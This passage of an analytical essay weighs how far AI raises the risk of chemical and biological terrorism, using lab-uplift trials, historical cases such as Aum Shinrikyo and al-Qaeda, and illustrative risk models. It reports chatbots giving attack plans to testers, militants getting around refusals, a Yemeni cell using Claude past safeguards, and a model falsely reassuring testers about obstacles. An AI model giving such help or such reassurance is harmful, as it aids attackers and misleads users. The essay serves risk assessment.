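Many practitioners expected this result because they think of biology as a craft, in which a beginner with perfect instructions will still contaminate samples, misjudge volumes and miss signs that something has gone wrong. Several details of the trial support this view. So few people passed the opening test of measuring liquids that the organisers loosened the standard for moving on. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Between the second week and the eighth, people with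 AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it raised their estimate of how much it would have helped them.

Other researchers think that tacit knowledge is a much weaker barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, late December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that words can convey what a technical project needs to succeed. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, models of that generation could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon, and safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier are falsely reassuring.

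The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn dangerous chemistry largely alone. It doesn't show how often such people succeed, because those who gave up caused no explosion that could be studied. Making an explosive also takes different skills from producing a virus. In the dialogues, Brent and McKelvey know enough biology to ask precise questions and recognise a good answer. The novices in Active Site's trial used newer models but often received bad advice.

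That bad advice is now important evidence for the other side. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, found that the models were often wrong, for example about which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Poor manual skill was therefore not the only reason participants failed. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give much more accurate advice on these points.

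The results for growing cells suggest the same conclusion. The researchers had expected this task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. If beginners can learn hand skills in a few weeks of practice, and models no longer make the mistakes that held people back on other tasks, a repeat of the trial could have a different result, but only running it again would show whether it does. Reflection reported in November 2026 that its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

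SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. People who know the work first-hand therefore disagree about how difficult it is. But the people calling these skills foundational learned them long ago, and only about one in seventeen of Active Site's novices completed three fairly basic tasks in eight weeks.

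Each camp may be right about a different group of people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors than beginners.

Anthropic has some evidence on trained users from a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. They scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. The exercise was done on paper, so nobody had to grow anything. Anthropic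 finds it hard to say whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon, but it applies the safeguards meant for a model that could.

Hands-on skill would matter less if machines did the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of biology tests for AI agents, reports that an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. In a separate project with the biosecurity firm Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The model learned from the results, which is closer to what a scientist does than answering test questions.

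Automation shifts the need for skill from a laboratory's users to the people who run it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments. People built and configured it, prepared and restocked the supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. A user of such a laboratory might need little skill, but would depend on its staff, who could notice what the user was doing. An attacker who wanted privacy would have to build and maintain a laboratory alone.

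### Delivery and the chemical weapons of the Islamic State

Most tests of AI cover the design and production of weapons. Götting thinks the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood, and general-purpose planning help may matter most there. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, had made a nerve agent by 1995 but released it so crudely that it killed far fewer people than it might have.

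Two related groups in Iraq and Syria provide the best evidence of what resources can and cannot achieve. From late 2006 to mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs that it hoped would spread lethal amounts of chlorine. Bergen quotes Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network, as saying that people were dying in the blasts but "nobody is dying from chlorine". American forces meanwhile worked to secure chlorine supplies and killed or captured many of the bombers.

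The Islamic State later had far more resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters, taxed and extorted a population larger than New York City's, and drew 40,000 recruits from around the world. Even so, it did not make an effective chemical weapon. It used crude chlorine devices dozens of times against Iraqi and Syrian Kurdish forces. Between 2015 and 2017 it also produced mustard gas and loaded it into bombs and rockets, but only at relatively low concentrations, well below the standard of the armies of the First World War.

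AI advice could have fixed some of these problems. An assistant with a good knowledge of chemistry might have helped the Islamic State find out why its product was weak. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's main problem was delivery. It kept using chlorine bombs for months despite poor results, so it either did not know of a better method or could not carry one out. Advice would have helped only if it did not know of one.

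Advice would not have given the Islamic State suitable equipment or a safe place to use it. The group was fighting several armies and a coalition that was bombing its territory, and its enemies were hunting the people involved. A group in that position may be unable to run a clean, undisturbed production line however well it understands the chemistry. The record does not show how much of the failure was due to ignorance and how much to war, so it provides no firm estimate of what AI would have added.

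It is also unclear whether either group was trying as hard as it could to cause mass casualties. The Islamic State used its chemicals largely on the battlefield, where frightening or displacing soldiers may have been enough. Bergen concludes from the whole history that terrorists failed because the barriers to entry were so high. Those barriers do seem to explain the quality of what they made, but a group that wanted only a battlefield weapon would have had less reason to try to overcome them.

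### How far the difficulty has eroded

For someone with a little scientific training, AI has removed most of the difficulty of finding information and a fair amount of the difficulty of planning, though it introduces errors that novices tend to miss. It has done little to make materials easier to get. Its effect on laboratory work was modest by mid-2025 and is probably larger now, since its advice has improved. Almost nothing is known about its effect on delivery.

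This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how this pattern affects an attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose the attacker has to pass all five stages, and AI helps most with the first two.

| Stage | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Planning | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Obtaining materials | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Laboratory production | 0.05 | 0.1 |
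| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.0007 | 0.007 |

AI makes success about ten times as likely, but a sensible group would still not try. The cult in the earlier example needed a chance of about 0.16 for an attempt to be worthwhile, and with AI it has less than 0.01. Even if AI made laboratory production certain, the overall chance would be only 0.07. Technical difficulty would still deter people who judge their chances accurately, but anyone who misjudged them and went ahead would be about ten times as dangerous as before.

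Forecasters also seem to see obstacles other than laboratory skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI.

The table understates attackers' chances in one respect, because it assumes a single try at each stage. Someone with a 0.1 chance of success per try in the laboratory has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. A model that diagnoses each failure quickly allows more tries in the same time and makes each one better than the last. As models improve, the difficulty could therefore fall fastest in laboratory production. Delivery allows much less practice, since a test release may expose the plot and a failed attack usually brings the police.

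## Fear of failure and the preference for guns and bombs

A group with a fair chance of success can still hold back because it thinks the chance is poor or because failure would do it too much harm. Technical difficulty depends on the weapon and the attacker's real skill, but fear of failure depends on the attacker's beliefs, which AI could change without making anyone more capable.

A group's decision to attack depends on how much it would lose by failing as well as on how likely it thinks success is. Under the decision rule, the cult without AI would attempt an attack once it put its chance of success at about 0.23. If its loss from failure were 40 instead of 10, it would wait until it put that chance at 0.39. Two groups with the same skills and the same estimate of their chances may therefore decide differently if one has more to lose.

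### Why untested weapons deter

Most terrorist groups are conservative about weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the think tank CSIS by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian. Mistakes expose a group's networks, deprive it of safe havens and put off its supporters. A new type of bomb that fails to explode embarrasses the group and wastes time and money it can't easily replace.

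Testing a weapon first could reduce the risk of failure, but CSIS points out that experiments make it easier for intelligence services to find the group. This is much less of a problem with conventional weapons. Fighters can practise with rifles in remote areas and learn from each bombing what to change next time. A group with a new chemical or biological weapon may have only the results of a few animal experiments, which are a poor guide to what would happen in a crowded station.

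This example uses invented numbers to show how much testing is worth. Suppose the cult thinks its design has a 0.2 chance of working. Success is worth 100 to the cult, its best conventional attack is worth 5, and preparing the weapon and failing in an attack are each worth −10. Using the weapon untested is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 − 10, or 2, so the cult prefers the conventional attack. If it could test the weapon safely, it would use the weapon only if it worked and would otherwise carry out the conventional attack. The project would then be worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 − 10, or 14. The test makes the project attractive even though it doesn't improve the weapon. But if the test has more than about a one in four chance of bringing the police, an outcome also worth −10, the project is worth less than the conventional attack.

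Failure does not always harm a group so much. Between 1990 and 1993 Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread a toxin and anthrax bacteria in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, the attempts killed nobody, and the police did not recognise them as attacks until after the subway attack of 1995. Attackers who spread a germ that does no harm may be free to try again, whereas a bomb that fails to go off leaves evidence in a public place. Groups that understand this should fear failure less with biological weapons than with most others, though they may struggle to find out what went wrong.

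### The cyanide plot against the New York subway

The best-known case of a group's leaders cancelling a chemical attack is al-Qaeda's plot against the New York subway. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that a cell had planned to release cyanide gas in subway cars, and that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, called the attack off in early 2003, about 45 days before it was due. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, gave much the same account in his 2007 memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, and wrote that Zawahiri cancelled the attack because he had something better in mind.

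Fear of failure is the first of at least four explanations for the decision. Al-Qaeda had tested poisons on dogs at its camps in Afghanistan, but it lost the camps in late 2001, so by 2003 it had nowhere comparable to test a weapon. The leaders may also have doubted the cell more than its device, or suspected that somebody had betrayed it.

They may instead have expected the attack to work but to kill too few people. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who had led the agency's work on the subject, argued in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) that the group could have carried out small attacks with crude materials, but that its leaders were holding out for weapons on a much larger scale. After September 11, a gas attack that killed a dozen people might have made the group seem to be in decline.

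The last explanation is about timing and retaliation. The United States was about to invade Iraq, partly on the grounds that terrorists might obtain such weapons, and a cyanide attack in New York would have strengthened its case for war.

Zawahiri's reported remark fits the third explanation best, because someone worried about retaliation would have little reason to look for a bigger attack. But the CIA learned of the remark second-hand, from an informant, and a leader might say the same thing to disappointed followers if his real reason was doubt about their competence. The fear of a small result is also hard to separate from the fear of failure, since leaders who have promised something greater than September 11 will count a small result as a failure.

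The difference between these two explanations matters little for whether AI assistance would erode the restraint, because a weapon sure to kill thousands would have answered either objection. In both cases the restraint was ability-based. It was motive-based only if the leaders were worried about the consequences of success. The evidence leans towards an ability-based restraint, but one cancelled plot, known from an informant and a few officials' memories, is a weak basis for conclusions about al-Qaeda, and a weaker one for conclusions about other groups.

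### Real odds and perceived odds

AI could weaken the fear of failure by making attacks more likely to succeed, or by making people think they are. This example uses invented numbers for ten years of attempts and assumes that five times as many people try when they believe success is more likely.

| What AI changes | Attempts | Real chance of success | Expected successes | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
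| Nothing | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Perceived odds only | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Real odds only | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Both | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

When only the perceived odds rise, nearly all the additional attempts fail, and the police make many more arrests. Successes still increase, because there are fifty attempts instead of ten. The table probably overstates this increase. People who try only because a chatbot encouraged them are likely to be less competent than those who would have tried anyway. If the forty additional attempts each had a 0.002 chance of success, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.18 instead of 0.5.

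Overconfidence might save some lives. A man who gives up a plan for a shooting to spend a year failing to grow bacteria may end up killing nobody, and his neighbours and suppliers have a year to notice him. People who hear about such failures could also learn that the work is harder than it looks. But if the police miss a failed attempt, the attacker gains experience, and investigators who are busy with many hopeless plots have less time for the one that might work.

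The real odds of success can also rise without anyone acting on them. A group that distrusts chatbots, or tried an early one and got nonsense, will still fear failure after better models appear.

Terrorists can come to believe that these weapons are easy to make because their enemies say so. *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004), by the journalist Alan Cullison, describes a 1999 memo he found on an al-Qaeda computer. In it, Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Public warnings about AI and biological weapons could have the same effect, even if the models give little real help.

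### Whether AI advice makes people overconfident

No published study measures how AI affects the confidence of would-be attackers, but experiments on harmless tasks suggest that people overrate their work when AI has helped with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

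Experienced people can also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which 16 programmers worked on projects they knew well. Afterwards they believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The misjudgement is more relevant here, because it concerned familiar work that the programmers had just finished.

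The way models write may contribute. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when they were no more accurate. Claude Mythos 5.1's tendency to reassure its testers about practical obstacles is more directly relevant.

A group might treat such reassurance as a substitute for the test it is afraid to carry out. Suppose a chatbot approves 90 percent of designs that would work and 80 percent of designs that would not. If the cult starts with a 0.2 chance that its design works, the chatbot's approval should raise that only to 0.22, just short of the 0.23 it needs. A member who took the approval at face value would think the weapon was almost certain to work.

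Laboratory work seems to correct some of this optimism. In Active Site's trial, faith in AI fell among novices who had access to it and rose among those who did not. People who have only heard about AI, or have only used it to write a plan, may therefore be the most overconfident. This suggests that AI could increase the number of people who start work on a weapon more than the number who try to use one, because many would discover how hard the work is and stop.

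A model that gives users realistic odds of success could instead strengthen their fear of failure. Experts who scored AI-assisted plans for Gupta and colleagues gave the biological plans a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. A user who heard that figure from a chatbot, and believed it, would have good reason to give up.

Militants who have used AI describe it as a way to avoid dangerous experiments. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former Boko Haram fighter told a Cambridge researcher, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). He was talking about the group's ordinary operations, where fighters soon find out whether the advice was right. A group developing a biological weapon could keep trusting wrong advice until the day of the attack.

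### Guns and bombs as the alternative

Even an attacker who does not fear failure will use a CBRN weapon only if he prefers it to a gun or a bomb. CSIS reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Attackers have had good reason to choose them. In June 2016 a single gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five, although their sender, the FBI concluded, was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. Olvera counts the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

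This comparison may somewhat understate how many people anthrax can kill, because the sender may not have been trying to kill as many as possible. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin. But ordinary bombs also compare well with what al-Qaeda's cell could have expected from cyanide in New York. In March 2004, a year after Zawahiri cancelled the cyanide attack, jihadists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 190 people.

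AI could make conventional attacks deadlier. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, military analyst Ryan Brobst notes that incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that better information can help with both. He contrasts the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. He probably overstates the role of information. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training and gathered thousands of pounds of explosive material, which a chatbot could not have done for them. Still, if AI closed even a fraction of that gap in deaths, conventional attacks would become considerably more attractive.

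Olvera argues from this that AI need not lead terrorists to switch to CBRN weapons. Whether the argument holds depends on how much AI improves each kind of attack.

Suppose an attacker only wants to kill as many people as possible on average, and a conventional attack has a 0.5 chance of killing 20 people without AI and a 0.7 chance of killing 30 with it. The chances for the biological attack come from the invented five-stage example.

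| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from the conventional attack | 10 | 21 |
| Chance that the biological attack succeeds | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| Deaths a successful biological attack must cause to be the better choice | More than about 14,000 | More than 3,000 |

AI has doubled the value of the conventional attack, but the biological attack has become more attractive by comparison because its chance of success grew by a larger factor. If AI had only doubled that chance too, the last figure would have risen slightly, to 15,000. Olvera's argument holds for this attacker as long as AI multiplies the value of conventional attacks by at least as much as it multiplies the chance of a successful biological one.

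That condition may become harder to meet. An attack that already works half the time can at most double its chance of success, while the chance for one that almost never works could rise many times over. To match that improvement, conventional attacks would have to kill more people each time, perhaps with larger bombs or with drones, which many militant groups already use.

But very few terrorists choose weapons by the average number of deaths they would cause. The attacker in the example would have to accept a 99.3 percent chance of failure even with AI, which most groups could not tolerate. Fear of failure therefore helps keep them using guns and bombs, and if AI weakened that fear, it would weaken the preference for those weapons too.

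The substitution argument fails for someone who wants more deaths than a bomb can cause. A better car bomb is almost useless to a person who hopes to kill a large part of humanity, so it would not replace a biological weapon. For this reason, CSIS sees a greater danger of mass-casualty biological attacks from cults and nihilistic individuals. Such people are rare, and the death toll that would require a biological weapon is higher than it may appear. The September 11 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people by conventional means, so someone who would be satisfied with a few hundred deaths does not need a disease.

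A drone attack can also be both conventional and CBRN. CSIS considers attacks on CBRN sites with AI-assisted drones an immediate risk. A group that damaged a chemical plant this way could release a dangerous substance without making or transporting it. Better conventional weapons would then add to the CBRN threat instead of drawing attackers away from it.

### What militants have done with AI

The most detailed evidence of how an armed group uses AI comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, and they came from both of the group's main factions, one of which is aligned with the Islamic State.

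They described a well-organised effort in which foreign jihadists, some linked to the Islamic State, brought laptops to the camps and trained selected commanders. Both factions set up special units to put questions to AI systems and pass the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the systems. The models sometimes refused to help, but trained members found ways around the refusals.

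Nearly all the reported uses concern familiar kinds of fighting. Members asked AI to identify captured equipment, find faults in weapons, improve explosives and explain what had gone wrong in an attack. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men into a battle and lost 60, and had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. According to ADF Magazine, which covers African security, commanders in the faction aligned with the Islamic State asked AI how their motorcycles could cross the trenches around army bases that were blocking their attacks.

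These accounts show that militants value AI, but Juelich did not measure how much it helped them and does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not have carried out without it. Former members may also exaggerate, or credit AI with what they learned from experience. The interviews are better evidence that AI raised the fighters' confidence than that it raised their chances of success.

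Individuals and small cells have used chatbots too. An October 2026 review from ICCT, a counterterrorism institute in The Hague, *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, identified at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. According to CSIS, investigators in India allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. American police described the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known person to use ChatGPT to build a bomb, Breaking Defense reports, and the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also asked a chatbot about explosives.

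A count like ICCT's is hard to interpret. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so we would expect some terrorists to have used them even if they made no difference. Police also examine suspects' phones after an arrest, which makes AI use easier to find in failed plots than in plots that nobody discovered.

Outside testing confirms that AI help with conventional attacks is available. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of the weeks or months GAO thought it would otherwise take. The companies objected that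 GAO had no control group to test whether a search engine would have worked as well, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). The objection is fair, because without a control group the test shows that safeguards failed but does not measure uplift.

Tech Against Terrorism has run broader tests. In the first, described in its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, around a third of the responses from 27 models gave usable help to an attacker. Bergen and ICCT both give this as a third of the models, which is a different result because a model may help with some requests and refuse others. By October 2026 the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty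 subject.

So far, militants seem to have used AI mainly to get better at what they already did, as one would expect from Olvera's argument. But Boko Haram's choices are weak evidence of what it would do with better models. ADF Magazine reports that Juelich's interviewees included commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024, when chatbots were far less useful for laboratory work than they are now. Neither faction has obtained a CBRN weapon, but some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons. If members held back only because bombs were more reliable, better advice on biology could change their minds.

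## The need for experts and trusted collaborators

Better advice might also let a group do without some of the people it would otherwise need. Most groups that have tried to make CBRN weapons sought out scientists, because a specialist brings knowledge of the subject, practical experience, and a legitimate reason to buy materials and use a laboratory. AI can replace much of the knowledge and some of the experience, but very little of the legitimate access.

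A cell in northern Yemen showed how far AI can replace knowledge, though its weapons were conventional. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members divided the work among several copies of the model, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Claude did the computer work, but the cell already had the hardware and knew how to work with it.

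Practised hands are harder to replace because they depend on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can coach but cannot hand over.

Access is the hardest thing for AI to replace when a terrorist group lacks an expert collaborator. A university microbiologist can order supplies without arousing much curiosity, and a chatbot can't provide that position. Ackerman and Jacome think a terrorist group would find it extraordinarily difficult to get an intact nuclear weapon without an insider or a rare breakdown of security, such as a coup. They also worry about insiders as a source of radioactive material and dangerous germs, particularly in countries that once had biological weapons programmes.

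AI can help someone fake a legitimate purpose. Anthropic found a user, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who had Claude identify intermediaries and draft emails that hid the Russian buyers of European goods. But this user already had an employer, a budget and trading partners. A plotter with none of these would have to invent them and hope no supplier checked.

### Aum Shinrikyo

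Aum Shinrikyo had all three things that specialists bring, so its failures show how little those things guarantee. The cult had tens of thousands of followers, who had donated hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited at Japan's best universities and bought equipment through its own companies. The police also treated it with considerable caution because it was a registered religion.

Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to biological weapons in 1990, after the cult's candidates lost badly in a parliamentary election. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, ran the work. According to Ackerman and Jacome, the cult experimented with anthrax, botulinum toxin, cholera, Q fever and Ebola between 1990 and 1995, without any known deaths.

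The chemical work went better. Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, made the nerve agent sarin, and in June 1994 members released it in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult. Eight people died. The cult also built a plant that was supposed to make sarin by the ton, but it never worked as planned. In January 1995 a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the leaders had their stock destroyed. In March, expecting a police raid, they had a small, impure batch made in a hurry. Members released it on five Tokyo subway trains on March 20. Ackerman and Jacome put the toll at 12 dead and more than 1,000 injured, and later counts of the dead are slightly higher.

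Analysts differ on why the biological programme failed. Ackerman and Jacome blame crude delivery and strains that could not cause serious disease. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), attach more importance to the people involved. They judged that Tsuchiya's training suited his task but Endo's had not prepared him to grow and spread bacteria. Danzig and colleagues also thought the cult's strict hierarchy got the programmes started and funded quickly but then distorted how members judged the results. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly blames poor organisation, including secrecy that kept members from learning from one another.

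AI would have helped with some of this. Endo was a virologist, and he could have asked a current model about the parts of biology he had never studied, since it has a good command of most of the field. It could also have given him an opinion from outside the hierarchy, which he seems to have needed badly. But the cult disliked bad news from its own scientists and might have ignored it from a chatbot too. Even after learning that a strain was harmless, the cult would still have had to find a dangerous one.

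Aum's chemists did make a real nerve agent, which is a reason not to rely too much on the group's failure with biological weapons. Bad luck and haste may explain part of the low toll. Because the release was so crude, AI advice on delivery might have helped Aum more than advice on biology.

### Al-Qaeda's weapons programme in Afghanistan

Al-Qaeda began looking for experts a few years after Aum did. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, describes the two who mattered most to its biological work: Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian army captain who had studied in the United States. She writes that they set up a laboratory in Afghanistan and obtained strains of anthrax, and that only the American invasion of late 2001 disrupted their work. American forces later found laboratories, videotapes of experiments, and plans for mustard gas and nerve agents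 in al-Qaeda's compounds.

Both men brought access as well as knowledge. Ahmed had a government research job and could attend scientific conferences in Europe, where questions about germs and equipment were normal. Sufaat owned a medical testing company. According to Harmouch, Sufaat later tried to restart the anthrax work using medical laboratories in Malaysia as cover, and planned to move it to Indonesia.

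Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda has never carried out a successful attack of this kind on the United States because the United States and its allies stopped it, by dismantling laboratories, killing or capturing technical staff and disrupting plots. She rejects the idea that it lacked ambition, intent or even technical capability. If she is right, neither kind of restraint explains al-Qaeda's record, and the danger depends mainly on how hard governments keep working to disrupt such groups.

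The years before the invasion fit Harmouch's claim badly. Al-Qaeda had a sanctuary, money, two trained men and little interference, and as far as anyone knows it did not produce a usable biological weapon. In a letter that American forces recovered, Ahmed admitted to Ayman al-Zawahiri that he had failed to find a strain that caused disease. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that the group never obtained one that did. The claim that Sufaat's work succeeded comes from Sufaat himself. Harmouch could answer that the programme would have succeeded if it had had more than two or three years. Perhaps it would have, but Aum failed with five years and more scientists.

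Her claim is much stronger for the years after 2001. Al-Qaeda lost its camps, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001. But this pressure worked largely by taking away the people and places the programme needed, so counterterrorism and al-Qaeda's incapacity are parts of the same explanation for this period.

Some of her other evidence shows ambition more than ability. She cites the London case of Kamel Bourgass. Police found castor beans, the source of ricin, and recipes for poisons in his flat, but laboratory tests found no ricin. She also quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who credits American agencies, especially the CIA and the NSA, with the absence of al-Qaeda attacks after September 11. He was in a position to know, but he was also praising his own agency. Outside pressure also doesn't easily explain why Zawahiri cancelled the cyanide plot in New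 York, unless he feared that somebody had betrayed the cell.

Harmouch reports that since 2021 al-Qaeda has regained havens in Afghanistan, with up to eight new training camps by 2024, while American intelligence agencies have lost much of their ability to monitor the country. If pressure had been the main obstacle, the weapons programme should be recovering. She documents several new books and statements by senior figures that call for such weapons, including a proposal to place talented young followers in elite universities, but no new laboratory. Weaker intelligence would probably miss a hidden laboratory, so the lack of evidence for one counts only slightly against her argument.

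The proposal about universities suggests that al-Qaeda's strategists, writing in 2020, still saw a shortage of scientists. AI would reduce that shortage where the missing knowledge is something a scientist can explain. It would have helped Ahmed less, because he knew what he needed but could not get it.

### Educated militants and scarce biologists

Militants are better educated than many people assume. In *The Madrassa Scapegoat* (2006), Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. All the masterminds had degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. Successful plotters may be better educated than the average militant, but *Engineers of Jihad*, a study by Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog of militants of several ideologies,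 also found a striking number of engineers. In an earlier paper on Islamist radicals, Gambetta and Hertog reported that about 44 percent of those whose university subject they could establish had studied engineering, and only a handful had studied the natural sciences.

An engineering background helps with making bombs and organising attacks, but engineers are not trained to grow viruses. A medical degree may not be enough either. In 2025 police in Gujarat arrested a doctor with links to the Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan. He had been preparing castor beans, which contain ricin, but ricin is hard to use against more than a few people.

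*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates how many people with different training could make a virus as complex as influenza if they had a laboratory. The last column of the table assumes a future AI system that coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning.

| Training | Number of people | Could make the virus now | Could make it with the AI coach |
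|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

These figures are judgements, and the jump from 1 to 11 percent is an assumption about a future system. They show why the education of militants could start to matter more. Suppose a group has ten members with ordinary science or engineering degrees, each with the same independent chance of being able to do the work. The chance that at least one of them can do it is about 0.10 now and would be 0.69 with the AI coach. To reach 0.67 today, a group would need five people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and no known terrorist group has come close to that, except perhaps Aum.

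The example somewhat overstates the group's capability. Righetti's middle row averages over everyone from biochemists to civil engineers, and militants are mostly closer to the civil engineers. He also assumes access to a laboratory, which a group of engineers would still have to find.

### Secrecy and the size of a plot

Every extra person in a plot can expose it. A member may confess, boast to a friend, quarrel with the leaders, sell information or already be on a police list. If each member independently has a 5 percent chance of exposing the plot in a given year, the probability that it stays secret for that year is 0.95 to the power of the number of members.

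| People who know | Chance of staying secret for one year | For five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The 5 percent is only an illustration, but with any similar figure, a small group's advantage grows from moderate in a short plot to enormous in a long project. If AI allowed three people to do the work of twenty, it would therefore help most with weapons that take years to develop.

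Specialists are probably more likely than the average member to expose a plot, because the group has to choose them for their skills instead of their loyalty. Suppose three old friends each have a 2 percent yearly chance of exposing the plot, and the chemist they need has a 20 percent chance. Recruiting the chemist cuts their chance of keeping the plot secret for a year from 94 percent to 75 percent. Some groups may give up when faced with a choice like this.

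Aum does not fit the illustration. If twenty people knew about its weapons work and each had a 5 percent yearly risk of exposing it, the cult would have had about one chance in 170 of keeping the secret for five years, but it kept working until 1995. It housed its most committed members in closed compounds and killed some who tried to leave, and the police were slow to act on warnings. The yearly risk from each person there must have been well below 5 percent. Size is a much bigger problem for a cell living among neighbours who might call the police.

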